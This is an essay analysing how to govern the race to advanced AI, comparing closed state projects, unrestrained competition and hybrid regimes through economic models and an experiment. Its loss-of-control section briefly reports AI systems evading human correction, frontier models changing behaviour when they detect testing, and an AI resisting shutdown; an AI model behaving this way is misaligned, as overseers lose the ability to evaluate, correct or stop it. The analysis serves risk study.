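# Between secret state projects and unrestrained competition: governing the race to advanced AI

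## The two extremes and what lies between them

Advanced AI means either artificial general intelligence (AGI), which does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people, or superintelligence, which far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that many people now expect AGI within a decade and a few maintain that it has already arrived. The organisations closest to AGI are the frontier developers, which train the most capable AI models of their time. At the end of 2026, the leading ones are private companies.

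People disagree about who should control the development of advanced AI and on what terms, and two answers mark the extremes. In a closed project, the owners hide development from the public, most of government and outside scientists, usually for military or security reasons. In unrestrained competition, rival firms develop AI with no binding rules on safety, disclosure or speed. An intermediate regime is any set of rules and institutions that leaves development neither fully closed under the state nor unlimited in the market. This definition is loose, so two people who both favour a middle course may want quite different things.

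### What each extreme would look like

The usual model for a closed project is the Manhattan Project, the secret American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes an AI counterpart in which the US government puts AGI development into a single project under its direct control. The government would not have to nationalise any company, because the Defense Production Act lets the executive branch compel firms to accept contracts that national defence requires and lets the president control the distribution of essential materials and services. A project that used most of the available computing power would leave too little for anyone else to train a frontier model. Whether the Act authorises this much control is open to dispute, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

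One argument for such a project is that it could better protect models from theft. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, can run the model. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which found that private companies may be unable to keep weights from a determined state without government help. A centralised project would be closed only if the government also hid it. Outside scientists then could not examine the models, most officials would not know what the models could do, and rival states would have to guess.

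Under unrestrained competition, each firm decides alone what to train, how much to test it, when to sell it and whether to publish the weights for anyone to download. The United States moved close to this at the federal level in January 2025, when the incoming administration overturned Executive Order 14110. Hastings-Woodhouse describes that order as the only binding federal regulation aimed specifically at frontier AI. It required developers to tell the government when they planned to train models with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps), and to disclose what they found when their own testers tried to elicit dangerous behaviour from a model. It did not require companies to run any particular test. Fully unrestrained competition does not exist. For example, American export controls still govern which advanced chips Nvidia may ship to China, although Washington has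 repeatedly loosened them.

### Ownership, visibility and speed

The contrast between state and market conflates three separate choices: who owns and directs development, who can see it, and how fast it may go.

Secrecy and public ownership don't always go together. A private firm can be as secretive as a ministry, training a model and using it internally for months while no outsider knows what the model can do. A catastrophe could begin in that period, for instance if someone steals the weights before release. CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, belongs to its member governments but publishes its results, and some writers want a "CERN for AI".

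Public ownership does not guarantee patience either. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, a 2021 essay by the defence analyst Paul Scharre, gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft with tilting rotors. Under schedule pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of one aerodynamic phenomenon, and that phenomenon later caused a crash that killed 19 service members. The figures come from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress and was able to inspect this one even though it was military.

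Each of the three choices can also be broken down further. Ownership and direction can be separate, as when a government pays private firms to pursue a goal it has set. Visibility depends on who is looking. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access to its internal models and records, may see almost everything while the public sees nothing. Rival states that strike a bargain need verification, which is any way for one party to check that another is keeping an agreement without relying on its word.

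Pacing is the deliberate choice to develop AI more slowly than is technically possible, so that safety work and institutions can keep up. The case for it rests on the hazard, the chance of a catastrophe per unit of time, given that it has not yet happened. A developer that hurries may raise the hazard for everyone while weighing only its own share of the possible loss. The hazard externality is the part of the danger that falls on others, which the developer therefore ignores.

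### Where some actual arrangements fall

On a close reading, the best-known call for a state project is a hybrid. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI its first recommendation. All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report as a whole. USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) lists two means, multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies and a "DX Rating", a defence priority that moves an order to the front of a supplier's queue. The recommendation contains nothing about state ownership or secrecy, though secrecy might well follow once the defence secretary was involved.

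Hastings-Woodhouse's proposed project would give the state far more control, but in other respects it would be further from the closed extreme. Congress would give a board of technical experts binding authority to approve or refuse the training of new models. Staff would have a protected channel for dissent, and both staff and leaders could trigger an emergency pause. To pass set checkpoints, the project would have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether centralisation is likely or wise, and aims to limit the damage if it happens.

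Other proposals would prevent any single nation from controlling development. Rendall and colleagues include an international monopoly on advanced AI research, similar to the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. Member states would presumably see one another's work and set its pace together. Rendall and colleagues add that such schemes face some of the obstacles that have long held up international control of atomic energy.

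American practice in December 2026 fits none of these designs. Private firms lead, and their commitments to the federal government are voluntary. Six companies have promised under a White House accord to hire external auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The government has also set up a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). According to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026), the Force has told AI laboratories to report incidents.

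| Arrangement | Who owns and directs | Who can see | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed project | The state | A few officials and cleared staff | As fast as possible |
| USCC programme | Firms own; the state pays and sets the goal | Left open | Racing is the stated aim |
| Hastings-Woodhouse's project | The state | The board, auditors and part of the executive branch | Fast, with checkpoints and a power to pause |
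| International monopoly | Several states jointly | Member states | As members agree |
| United States, December 2026 | Private firms | Auditors whom the firms hire; the Force, through incident reports | As firms choose |
| Unrestrained competition | Private firms | Whomever the firms admit | As firms choose |

The American row is close to unrestrained competition on ownership and speed, and differs mainly on visibility. Many in government want to keep it that way. When the USCC was pressing its recommendation early in 2025, Axios (2025) noted that the Trump administration and Congress preferred to regulate the industry lightly. The administration has since said it is determined to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers", and in September 2026 the president said that a smart president was all that was needed to rein in AI.

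### Four kinds of catastrophe

Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. Rendall and colleagues trace the danger to how developers train these systems. Developers reward a system's behaviour but largely don't know why it behaves that way, and many different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training but different behaviour afterwards. Frontier models can often tell when someone is testing them, and sometimes change their behaviour in response. Even without malice, a system could do great harm as a by-product of pursuing its goals, for example by consuming resources that people need. It would also have reason to prevent a shutdown, which would stop it from achieving almost any goal.

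The probability of this is still unsettled. In a 2023 survey that the paper cites, 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence that same year and found it hard to be extremely confident either that such AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

AI could lead to war or sabotage between states in several ways. Military automation shortens the time for decisions in a crisis and might extend to nuclear launch, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so two states might each go to war expecting to win. And a government that believed its rival was about to gain a decisive lead might attack first, with cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. Rendall and colleagues doubt that preventive war is likely, because policymakers tend to dismiss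 superintelligence as science fiction and the two leading countries both have nuclear weapons. But they think an attack would become more likely if one side could plainly see the other's systems rapidly improving themselves.

Seizure of power by a few means that a small group inside a government or company, foreign or domestic, uses advanced AI to escape the checks others place on it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the United States in 2024 to race ahead, partly because he feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent and partly because a lead could give it time for safety work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* replies that an American monopoly could empower dictators at home. Hastings-Woodhouse likewise argues that a state project should prepare for power grabs from within.

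Misuse can happen even when an AI system is obedient and no ruler is seeking power. Someone could steal a model, or download one whose weights a firm has published, and use it for a purpose such as designing a new biological weapon. Once a firm has published a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies.

Rendall and colleagues divide the risks of a race differently, into being overtaken by a rival, triggering a war, and losing control of superintelligence. They mention misuse and the seizure of power only in passing. Being overtaken is a loss to one state, and becomes a catastrophe for everyone only if the winner abuses its position. They include it because they are examining what a government risks when it decides to race. Governments race because they fear falling behind, but at most one party can win, and it may not be the United States. War or loss of control would harm the winner too.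 The framework suits rivalry between states better than rivalry between firms, where theft and careless release matter more.

### The dispute over the term "arms race"

Donald Trump has proclaimed that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and the USCC's recommendation explicitly refers to racing. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre argues that military competition in AI is not an arms race. He regards AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity rather than a weapon, and says its largest benefits to national power may come through the civilian economy. He also applies the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race, which requires two or more rivals to increase their military spending abnormally fast, by more than 10 per cent a year and sometimes by 20 to 25. The historical norm is 4 to 5 per cent. One estimate put American defence research on AI at $5 billion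 in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 per cent of the Pentagon's budget.

Scharre prefers the term "security dilemma", in which the steps one state takes to make itself safer leave others less safe. This does not reassure him, because states that believe they are in a race may field systems before they finish testing them, regardless of how much they spend. His spending figures are now six years old, and a test based on military spending will tend to miss a contest carried out through commercial laboratories. Federal contracts of the kind the USCC wants would make the test harder to ignore.

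Rendall and colleagues compare the dangers with those of past arms races, but they doubt that two parties are racing. They do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. China is not obviously talking or acting as though it means to reach superintelligence first, and they quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that people associated with the United States have constructed and promoted almost all of the story of such a race. The US decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China under certain conditions also fits poorly with the idea that the United States is determined to win a race. They worry that China may feel compelled to join if the story becomes widely accepted.

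The claim about China covers only its conduct "in public". Outsiders would see little of a closed Chinese project, if one existed, so public restraint is only modest evidence that no race is under way.

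## Why developers who share a danger still race

Self-interest isn't enough to keep developers careful, even though a catastrophe that destroyed everyone would also destroy the developer that caused it. This is because hurrying improves a developer's chance of winning a large prize, and most of the danger from hurrying falls on others.

### What a developer leaves out

Suppose three firms are each worth 100. One of them could speed up, which would add one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe that wipes out all three, so each firm's expected loss is 1. If the head start also raises the faster firm's expected winnings by 1.5, taken from its rivals, that firm gains 0.5 by speeding up, even though the three firms together lose 3. The other two firms face the same choice. Once all three have sped up, nobody is ahead, the chance of catastrophe has risen by three points, and each firm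 has an expected loss of 3.

The loss of 2 that the first firm ignored is the part of its hazard externality that falls on other firms. Everyone else bears further losses. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes this as a collective action problem, in which companies end up with less safety than they would prefer. A price war is also a collective action problem for companies, but customers gain from it, and antitrust law exists partly to stop companies from agreeing to end one. A race to cut safety is more like pollution, because the public loses too.

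*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the harsher conclusion that the shared catastrophe does not affect the decision at all. Winner and loser suffer it alike, so it cancels out when a developer compares deploying now with letting a rival deploy first. The developer then races as if there were no danger, however large the catastrophe would be. This seems too strong if a developer's own speed adds to the total danger, since slowing down would then make it somewhat safer. Whether that gain in safety outweighs the prize depends on the size of each.

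### Li Gan's model

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate the two incentives. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models three laboratories during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over this period. Each lab divides its compute (its chips, data centres and electricity) between customers, i, capability research, x, and safety research, s:

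i + x + s = 1

A lab's total compute, K, doubles every six months. The speed of progress is

dF/dt = φ(F) × √(xK)

where φ(F) is the productivity of research. It rises tenfold over the takeoff, because better models help to build their successors. The square root means that a lab must quadruple its research compute to double its pace. A lab that slows down also reaches each later stage with more compute, so it loses less time than one might expect. Halving the research share from 50 to 25 per cent delays the end of the takeoff only from 18 months to 22.1.

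The hazard at any moment is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

The first term, h(F), is the danger of using a model of a given capability. The second is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, so this danger grows with the pace of progress. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers. If a lab spends 5 per cent of its compute on safety, a year of research cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36 per cent of what it would otherwise be. Adding up λ over the whole takeoff gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

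Delay therefore exposes the world to dangerous models for more months, but it also gives the world more safety knowledge by the time each new model arrives. Gan calls the net effect the value of a month, V, which is the amount by which one more month of delay reduces H. In Gan's model, if safety research produced no knowledge, V would be negative and even perfectly coordinated labs would have no reason to slow down.

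At the end of the takeoff, one lab wins a commercial prize. A head start improves a lab's odds without guaranteeing victory: a lab one year ahead of two level rivals wins with a probability of 55 per cent, compared with one third if all three are level. Each lab chooses its research share to maximise

e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (Πp + B)

The first factor is the chance that no catastrophe occurs, and H includes the hazard from every lab. The second factor discounts the value of arriving at month T, at a rate r of 0.25 per cent a month. In the brackets, Π is the prize, p is the lab's chance of winning it, and B is what the lab is worth even if it loses.

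Gan then asks when a lab would accept one more month of delay. Under a common rule that sets the same research share for every lab, all of them slow together. Somebody still wins the prize, so the only cost is the discount, and the labs as a group accept the month if

V ≥ r

A lab that slows by itself removes only its own part of the industry's hazard, one Nth of it if there are N labs. It still pays the full discount, and its odds of winning the prize get worse. It accepts the month only if

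V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here κ measures how strongly the contest rewards a head start, and π, which Gan sets at one half, is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake. With three labs, a month of delay is acceptable under the common rule if it cuts cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025. A racing lab accepts the same delay only if the cut is at least 0.083, which is 33 times as large. Of that 0.083, discounting accounts for 0.0025, the hazard externality for 0.005 and the contest for 0.075.

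Gan presents the inputs as scenario assumptions, not estimates. Several come from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation published in August 2026. In that example, three companies racing at full speed take 18 months and have a 75 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance falls to about 40 per cent if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan uses the 40 per cent figure to work out how quickly safety research reduces the hazard, so that rate, on which the case for delay depends, also comes from a judgment.

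### How much the race adds to the danger

| Situation | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Separate labs, but speed earns no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, with a delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule nearly halts capability research. Labs still finish the takeoff because compute that doubles every six months grows nearly 3,000-fold in 69 months, though chipmakers and power companies might not be able to sustain that growth. The rule maximises the labs' joint payoff and leaves out both the losses a catastrophe would inflict on everyone else and customers' gains from better models, so 69 months isn't an estimate of the best pace for society. The last row may be closer to what governments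 would accept, and it leaves the chance of catastrophe near one half.

Requiring more safety research helps less if labs can still race. In Gan's model, when every lab must spend a quarter of its compute on safety instead of 5 per cent, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 53.6 per cent. Adding a common rule on speed lowers it to 4.1 per cent. Without that rule, labs offset part of the benefit by putting all their remaining compute into capability research, leaving none for customers. This exaggerates what real firms would do, because labs in the model earn nothing from customers during the takeoff and so lose nothing by dropping them. But labs also speed up when safety research becomes more productive, which cancels between 26 and 34 per cent of the reduction in risk.

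How much of the danger comes from the prize for speed rather than the hazard externality depends on which one Gan removes first. Removing the prize first lowers the probability from 75 to 12 per cent, which closes 91 per cent of the gap between the race and the common rule. If Gan first makes each lab count all the danger from its own research, the probability falls to 33 per cent, and the prize explains only the remaining 39 per cent of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, the prize explains 65 per cent. The results differ so much because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger behaves as if every private gain from speed, including the prize, were three times as large.

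The contest matters less if AI is less dangerous. When Gan assumes a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the contest accounts for 69 per cent of the gap if it is removed first and 20 per cent if it is removed second. The average is 44 per cent, so the hazard externality accounts for more than half of the gap.

These shares are weaker evidence about real laboratories than their precision suggests. Gan had no measurement of how strongly the market rewards a head start, and chose κ so that racing labs would put half their compute into capability research. The contest's share is therefore whatever discounting and the hazard externality leave unexplained. If labs really race that hard despite that much danger, something besides those two forces must be driving them, and a prize for arriving early is a plausible candidate.

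### Slowing alone, and adding rivals

A lab that slows down alone achieves much less than a rule that binds everyone. If one of the three labs cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two slow only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent, which is 27 per cent of the reduction the rule would achieve. If one lab cuts its research to 10 per cent, its rivals barely react and the probability is 68 per cent, compared with 52 per cent if all three made the same cut. Small cuts can even make rivals speed up if the prize is less than three times what a losing lab keeps. A promise by all three to slow down wouldn't hold without enforcement, because each would gain by breaking it.

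*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) gives a more hopeful account of restraint by one firm. In its model, each firm splits scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but delays arrival. According to a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three researchers teach, if one company can convincingly commit to moving cautiously, its competitors should slow down as well, and all of them can end up better off. The commitment has to be convincing because a rival that doubts it has no reason to respond.

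In the same model, each firm expects to gain from achieving AGI as long as the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms keep racing even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. According to Dziuda, this is because a firm would suffer the catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win. This could explain why some heads of AI companies warn of disaster while spending billions on development, and why they might sincerely want regulation that also binds their competitors.

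Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues hold the industry's total resources fixed and find that dividing them among more firms shifts them towards speed, which raises the risk. Gan assumes that each new lab brings its own compute and still finds that more labs make the race worse. In Gan's model, two labs put 11 per cent of their compute into capability research and face a 53 per cent chance of catastrophe. Three labs put in 50 per cent and face a 75 per cent chance, while four or five put in 95 per cent and face an 81 per cent chance. These figures assume that the industry's total hazard depends on how hard the labs work, not on how many there are. If each lab instead adds a fixed danger of its own, individual labs may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, from one lab to five.

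*Competitively irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025), another model by one of the same economists, gives the opposite result, with additional players making everyone less reckless. Competitors all end up at the same level of activity even if they value the prize differently, and the most reckless of them alone determines which levels can last. So theory does not settle whether five frontier developers are more dangerous than three. Polborn and Gan do agree that going from one developer to two adds danger. With a single developer, Gan's condition for a racing lab becomes identical to the condition for the common rule, and in Polborn's model the danger arises because there are at least two competitors.

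### Where the model stops fitting

If the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no value of κ makes labs choose to put half their compute into research. The same total danger is then packed into fewer months, so each extra month of exposure adds more risk and labs have more reason to hurry through. That threshold falls within the range of the AI Futures Project's published median forecasts for this stretch, which run from 9 to 18 months. If Gan keeps κ at its original value and shortens the takeoff to 12 months, the labs race even harder and put 95 per cent of their compute into research.

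The fit also fails if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 per cent, because discounting and the hazard externality are then enough to push labs past the 50 per cent share without the contest. Surveys of AI researchers report median probabilities of 5 to 10 per cent, though these are not conditional on a full-speed takeoff, which ought to be more dangerous than the average future. The fit fails in a third way if the risk remaining after a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff is above about 49 per cent. Gan treats the AI Futures Project's 40 per cent figure as this remaining risk, so a modest disagreement about what a year of safety research can accomplish is enough to break the fit.

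The model also assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff does, on the grounds that a system more capable than any scientist, if still under control, could help align its successors. Perhaps its most important simplification is that each lab picks one research share and keeps it for the whole takeoff, whereas real firms watch each other and react.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment. Safety advances at a steady rate, and the danger begins when the more capable firm gets ahead of it. A disaster ends both firms' profits. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, permanent racing is no longer stable, and a leader that gets too far ahead of safety will pause until safety or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of danger, either racing or pacing can be stable, so the firms' expectations of each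 other may decide which happens.

Shared danger can therefore restrain rivals that respond to each other, without any government forcing them. Faster progress in safety makes restraint more likely, but does not rule out a race even when safety advances almost as fast as capability can. Restraint also depends on firms being able to see what their rivals have built. Firms would presumably also have to recognise that the danger is high, which is hard to know about a catastrophe that has never happened.

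### An experiment with human players

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of people recruited online played companies in a technological race. Of 471 recruits, 340 completed the experiment, and the main analysis covers 338. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and also paid more immediately. After the fifth round, the game had a 20 per cent chance of ending each round, and the average game lasted 9.56 rounds. The player who had moved further by the end won a prize worth £2.

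A winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this grew with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. Players chose Unsafe 64.0 per cent of the time in the 10 per cent group, 55.8 per cent in the 60 per cent group and 56.4 per cent in the 90 per cent group. The 10 per cent group differed from the other two by about a third of a standard deviation (0.34 and 0.32), while the 60 and 90 per cent groups barely differed from each other (0.03).

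Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would choose more safely at 90 per cent risk than at 60, and that a player's general taste for risk would predict Unsafe choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10 per cent risk group later, and 69 per cent of its players came from South Africa, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent risk group. The one visible effect of risk may therefore partly reflect who was playing.

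The central findings come from exploratory analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han ran after these predictions had failed. The clearest finding is that players copied each other. In the simpler regressions, the odds of choosing Unsafe more than doubled if the opponent had chosen it in the previous round. In the regression they had planned in advance, which allows each pair its own baseline, the effect was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

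The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. Each further step ahead cut the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter (a coefficient of −0.296, p = 0.048), but only when both players had just chosen Safe. The effect was not significant in the same regression without players' first-round choices.

The risk in this experiment was also private. A setback cost the winner their earnings but did not affect the loser, so the results bear only on how the prize influences risk-taking. Because every player had a rival, the experiment also cannot show whether people would have taken less risk without one. It does show many people taking a large personal risk to win a small race. A version in which one player's setback ruined both would be closer to the situation in Gan's model.

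### The same incentives between states

State projects face these incentives too. Polborn begins with 1942, when the American and German atomic bomb projects each had reason to believe that whoever built a working weapon first would probably gain a decisive advantage in the war. Rendall and colleagues expect similar reasoning in a race for superintelligence, where officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes the extreme case, in which a state sees coming second as an infinite loss, so dismantling its own safeguards becomes rational.

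This weakens one of the better arguments for a state project. Merging a country's laboratories would end the contest between them, and if no other country were close, Gan's formula suggests that the project could go slowly. With a foreign rival, two racers remain, and each may believe that it has everything to lose. For two developers, with the prize treated as everything at stake, the formula gives a threshold of 0.080 for accepting a month's delay, compared with 0.083 for three competing firms. Gan calibrated the model for companies, so the figure is only illustrative, but it shows how a larger prize can cancel the benefit of fewer competitors.

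States might still restrain themselves. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, in which case pacing could be stable if both governments recognised the danger as high. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the view, held by advocates of racing, that the contest is a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. It argues that racing makes the opponent more likely to race and that the benefits of winning may be smaller than advocates suppose, so racing may not serve even a selfish state. A government that accepted this argument could slow down out of self-interest. One that did not would need an agreement with its rival, because no authority can impose a common rule on both states as a government can on firms within its borders.

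## Whether rivals race harder when they can see each other

Where no authority can impose a common pace, rivals have to restrain each other, and much then depends on what each knows about the other. Researchers who have modelled such races disagree about whether secrecy makes them worse. Many people believe it always does, because a developer that can't see its rival will assume the worst and hurry. In some models, however, information makes developers more reckless, while in others a race may never stop without it.

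### When each team chooses only once

The case against letting rivals see each other begins with a simple game in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

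Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, μ, determines how much skill matters compared with recklessness. Abandoning every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, which is a lot if μ is 1 and little if μ is 10.

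Suppose first that no team knows any capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this close to the state of AI research at the time, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − (1 − e)s, or es, so the expected gain is ε × es/μ. The cost is the extra danger if the team would have won anyway, which is ε/n. No team wants to change its choice when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

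s = μ/(ne)

or at 1 if this is more than 1.

Now suppose that everyone knows every capability, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. To overtake a leader whose safety is s, the second team must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then also the value it can expect from winning. If it stays behind, it can expect (1 − e)s. Overtaking doesn't pay as long as s − Δ is no greater than (1 − e)s, so the highest safety level the leader can afford is

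s = Δ/e

again with a maximum of 1.

With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, teams with no information choose a safety level of one half, and the probability of disaster is 50 per cent. With full information, the leader's safety level equals its lead. The average gap between two random numbers from 0 to 1 is one third, so the average probability of disaster is about 67 per cent. An informed leader is more careful than a team with no information only if its lead is greater than one half, which happens a quarter of the time. In the other cases, it takes fewer precautions because it knows that a rival is close enough to overtake it.

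It is tempting to conclude that seeing the rival caused the extra danger, but Armstrong and colleagues also solve the case in which each team knows only its own capability. With the same numbers, a team of capability c then chooses a safety level of c/2. The winner's capability averages two thirds, so its safety averages one third and the probability of disaster is again 67 per cent. The whole increase therefore comes from teams learning their own strength, and learning the rival's adds nothing on average. Other values in the same formulas give different results:

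| Two teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Total ignorance is safest in every row, but developers can hardly avoid knowing their own strength. That leaves the last two columns, where seeing a rival's capability can make the race either safer or more dangerous. When teams know only their own capability, weak teams take the risks, so the outcome is dangerous only if the winner is weak, which means every team must be weak. When teams know everyone's capability, danger requires only that the second team be close behind the first. Both situations become rarer as skill matters more, but the chance that all teams are weak falls faster.

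Enmity matters as much as information. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust, and suggest that sharing technology or agreeing on common aims could reduce enmity. When μ = 1, fully informed teams with an enmity of 0.5 face a 42 per cent chance of disaster, compared with 50 per cent for completely ignorant teams with an enmity of 1. Openness could therefore make even this race safer if it made the rivals less hostile.

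### How much luck decides

In that game the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. They model two states, and call the difference between a state's capability and its safety level its performance, k. The first state wins with probability

exp(mk₁) / [exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)]

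where m is the decisiveness of the race. If one state is ahead by 0.1, it wins 52 per cent of the time when m = 1, 65 per cent when m = 6 and 88 per cent when m = 20. As m grows without limit, the model becomes that of Armstrong and colleagues.

States that learn a rival's capability compete less if the gap is wide but cut safety to win if it is narrow. In a highly decisive race, the danger from narrow gaps can outweigh the benefit from wide ones, because a small advantage is likely to settle the outcome. In a less decisive race, cutting safety gains a state little even when its rival is equally capable, and public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge, where each state knows only its own. With high enmity (0.9) and μ = 1.44, public and private knowledge are equally dangerous at about m = 6. Having no knowledge of any state's capability, including one's own, is never more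 dangerous than private knowledge.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with four historical cases. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his country's production of long-range missiles. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rapidly built up its own force. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, and by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. They treat this as a dangerous race under private information with a large perceived gap. The launch of Sputnik, also in October 1957, is their example of a dangerous race under public information with a small gap, because the United States launched a satellite only four months later.

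Their two calmer cases are South Africa and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons without prompting its rivals to race. Under the treaty, most states that are known to be far behind accept peaceful nuclear technology instead of competing.

These cases show that the mechanism is plausible, but they test it only weakly. The missile race and the space race involved the same two countries in the same month, so the conclusion depends heavily on how one classifies them. Khrushchev's boast supplied false information, which isn't quite the same as a lack of information. The missile race produced a larger arsenal, whereas the disaster in the model comes from using a technology whose developers neglected safety.

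A race is more decisive when developers know what additional effort will achieve, as they often do in its last stages or when a new technology extends an existing one. In 2023 Emery-Xu and colleagues cited the excitement over large language models as an example of possibly unfounded hype, since experts thought human-level AI was decades away. Expected timelines have shortened since then. If developers have also become more certain about what additional computing power will achieve, the race has moved towards the range in which knowing a rival's position is dangerous.

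A distant rival is sometimes more worrying than a close one. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) study when states deploy a technology before they have learned how to limit its risks. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state isn't very capable, the trailing state doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that an earlier version of this work found more risk with a wide gap than with a narrow one when the rivals were very hostile.

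### When rivals can respond

In all these games except the last, each side makes one choice that the other cannot respond to. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the September 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh from the previous section, the two firms can respond to each other by changing speed. Each firm's maximum speed is 1. The safety threshold, the level of capability that safety work can currently handle, rises at a fixed speed g < 1. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at the smaller rate β with its rival's.

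A firm that follows the racing strategy always develops at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, a leader that gets too far ahead of safety pauses, while a firm that is behind races to catch up. Firms that are level advance together along the threshold. If they are slightly past it, they pause, and if they are far past it, they race, because they would lose too much by waiting for safety.

Racing adds 1 − g more capability per unit of time than pacing. If both firms race, their profits therefore grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up growth of (1 − g)α. Which strategies can last depends on how these two numbers compare with the effective hazard, λ. This is the constant rate of disaster that would give endless racing from the safety threshold the same value it has in the model.

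| Effective hazard | What can last | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing | Both firms earn more by racing than by pacing |
| Between the two numbers | Racing or pacing | Both firms earn more by pacing, but racing is still the best reply to a rival that always races |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing | A leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival always races |

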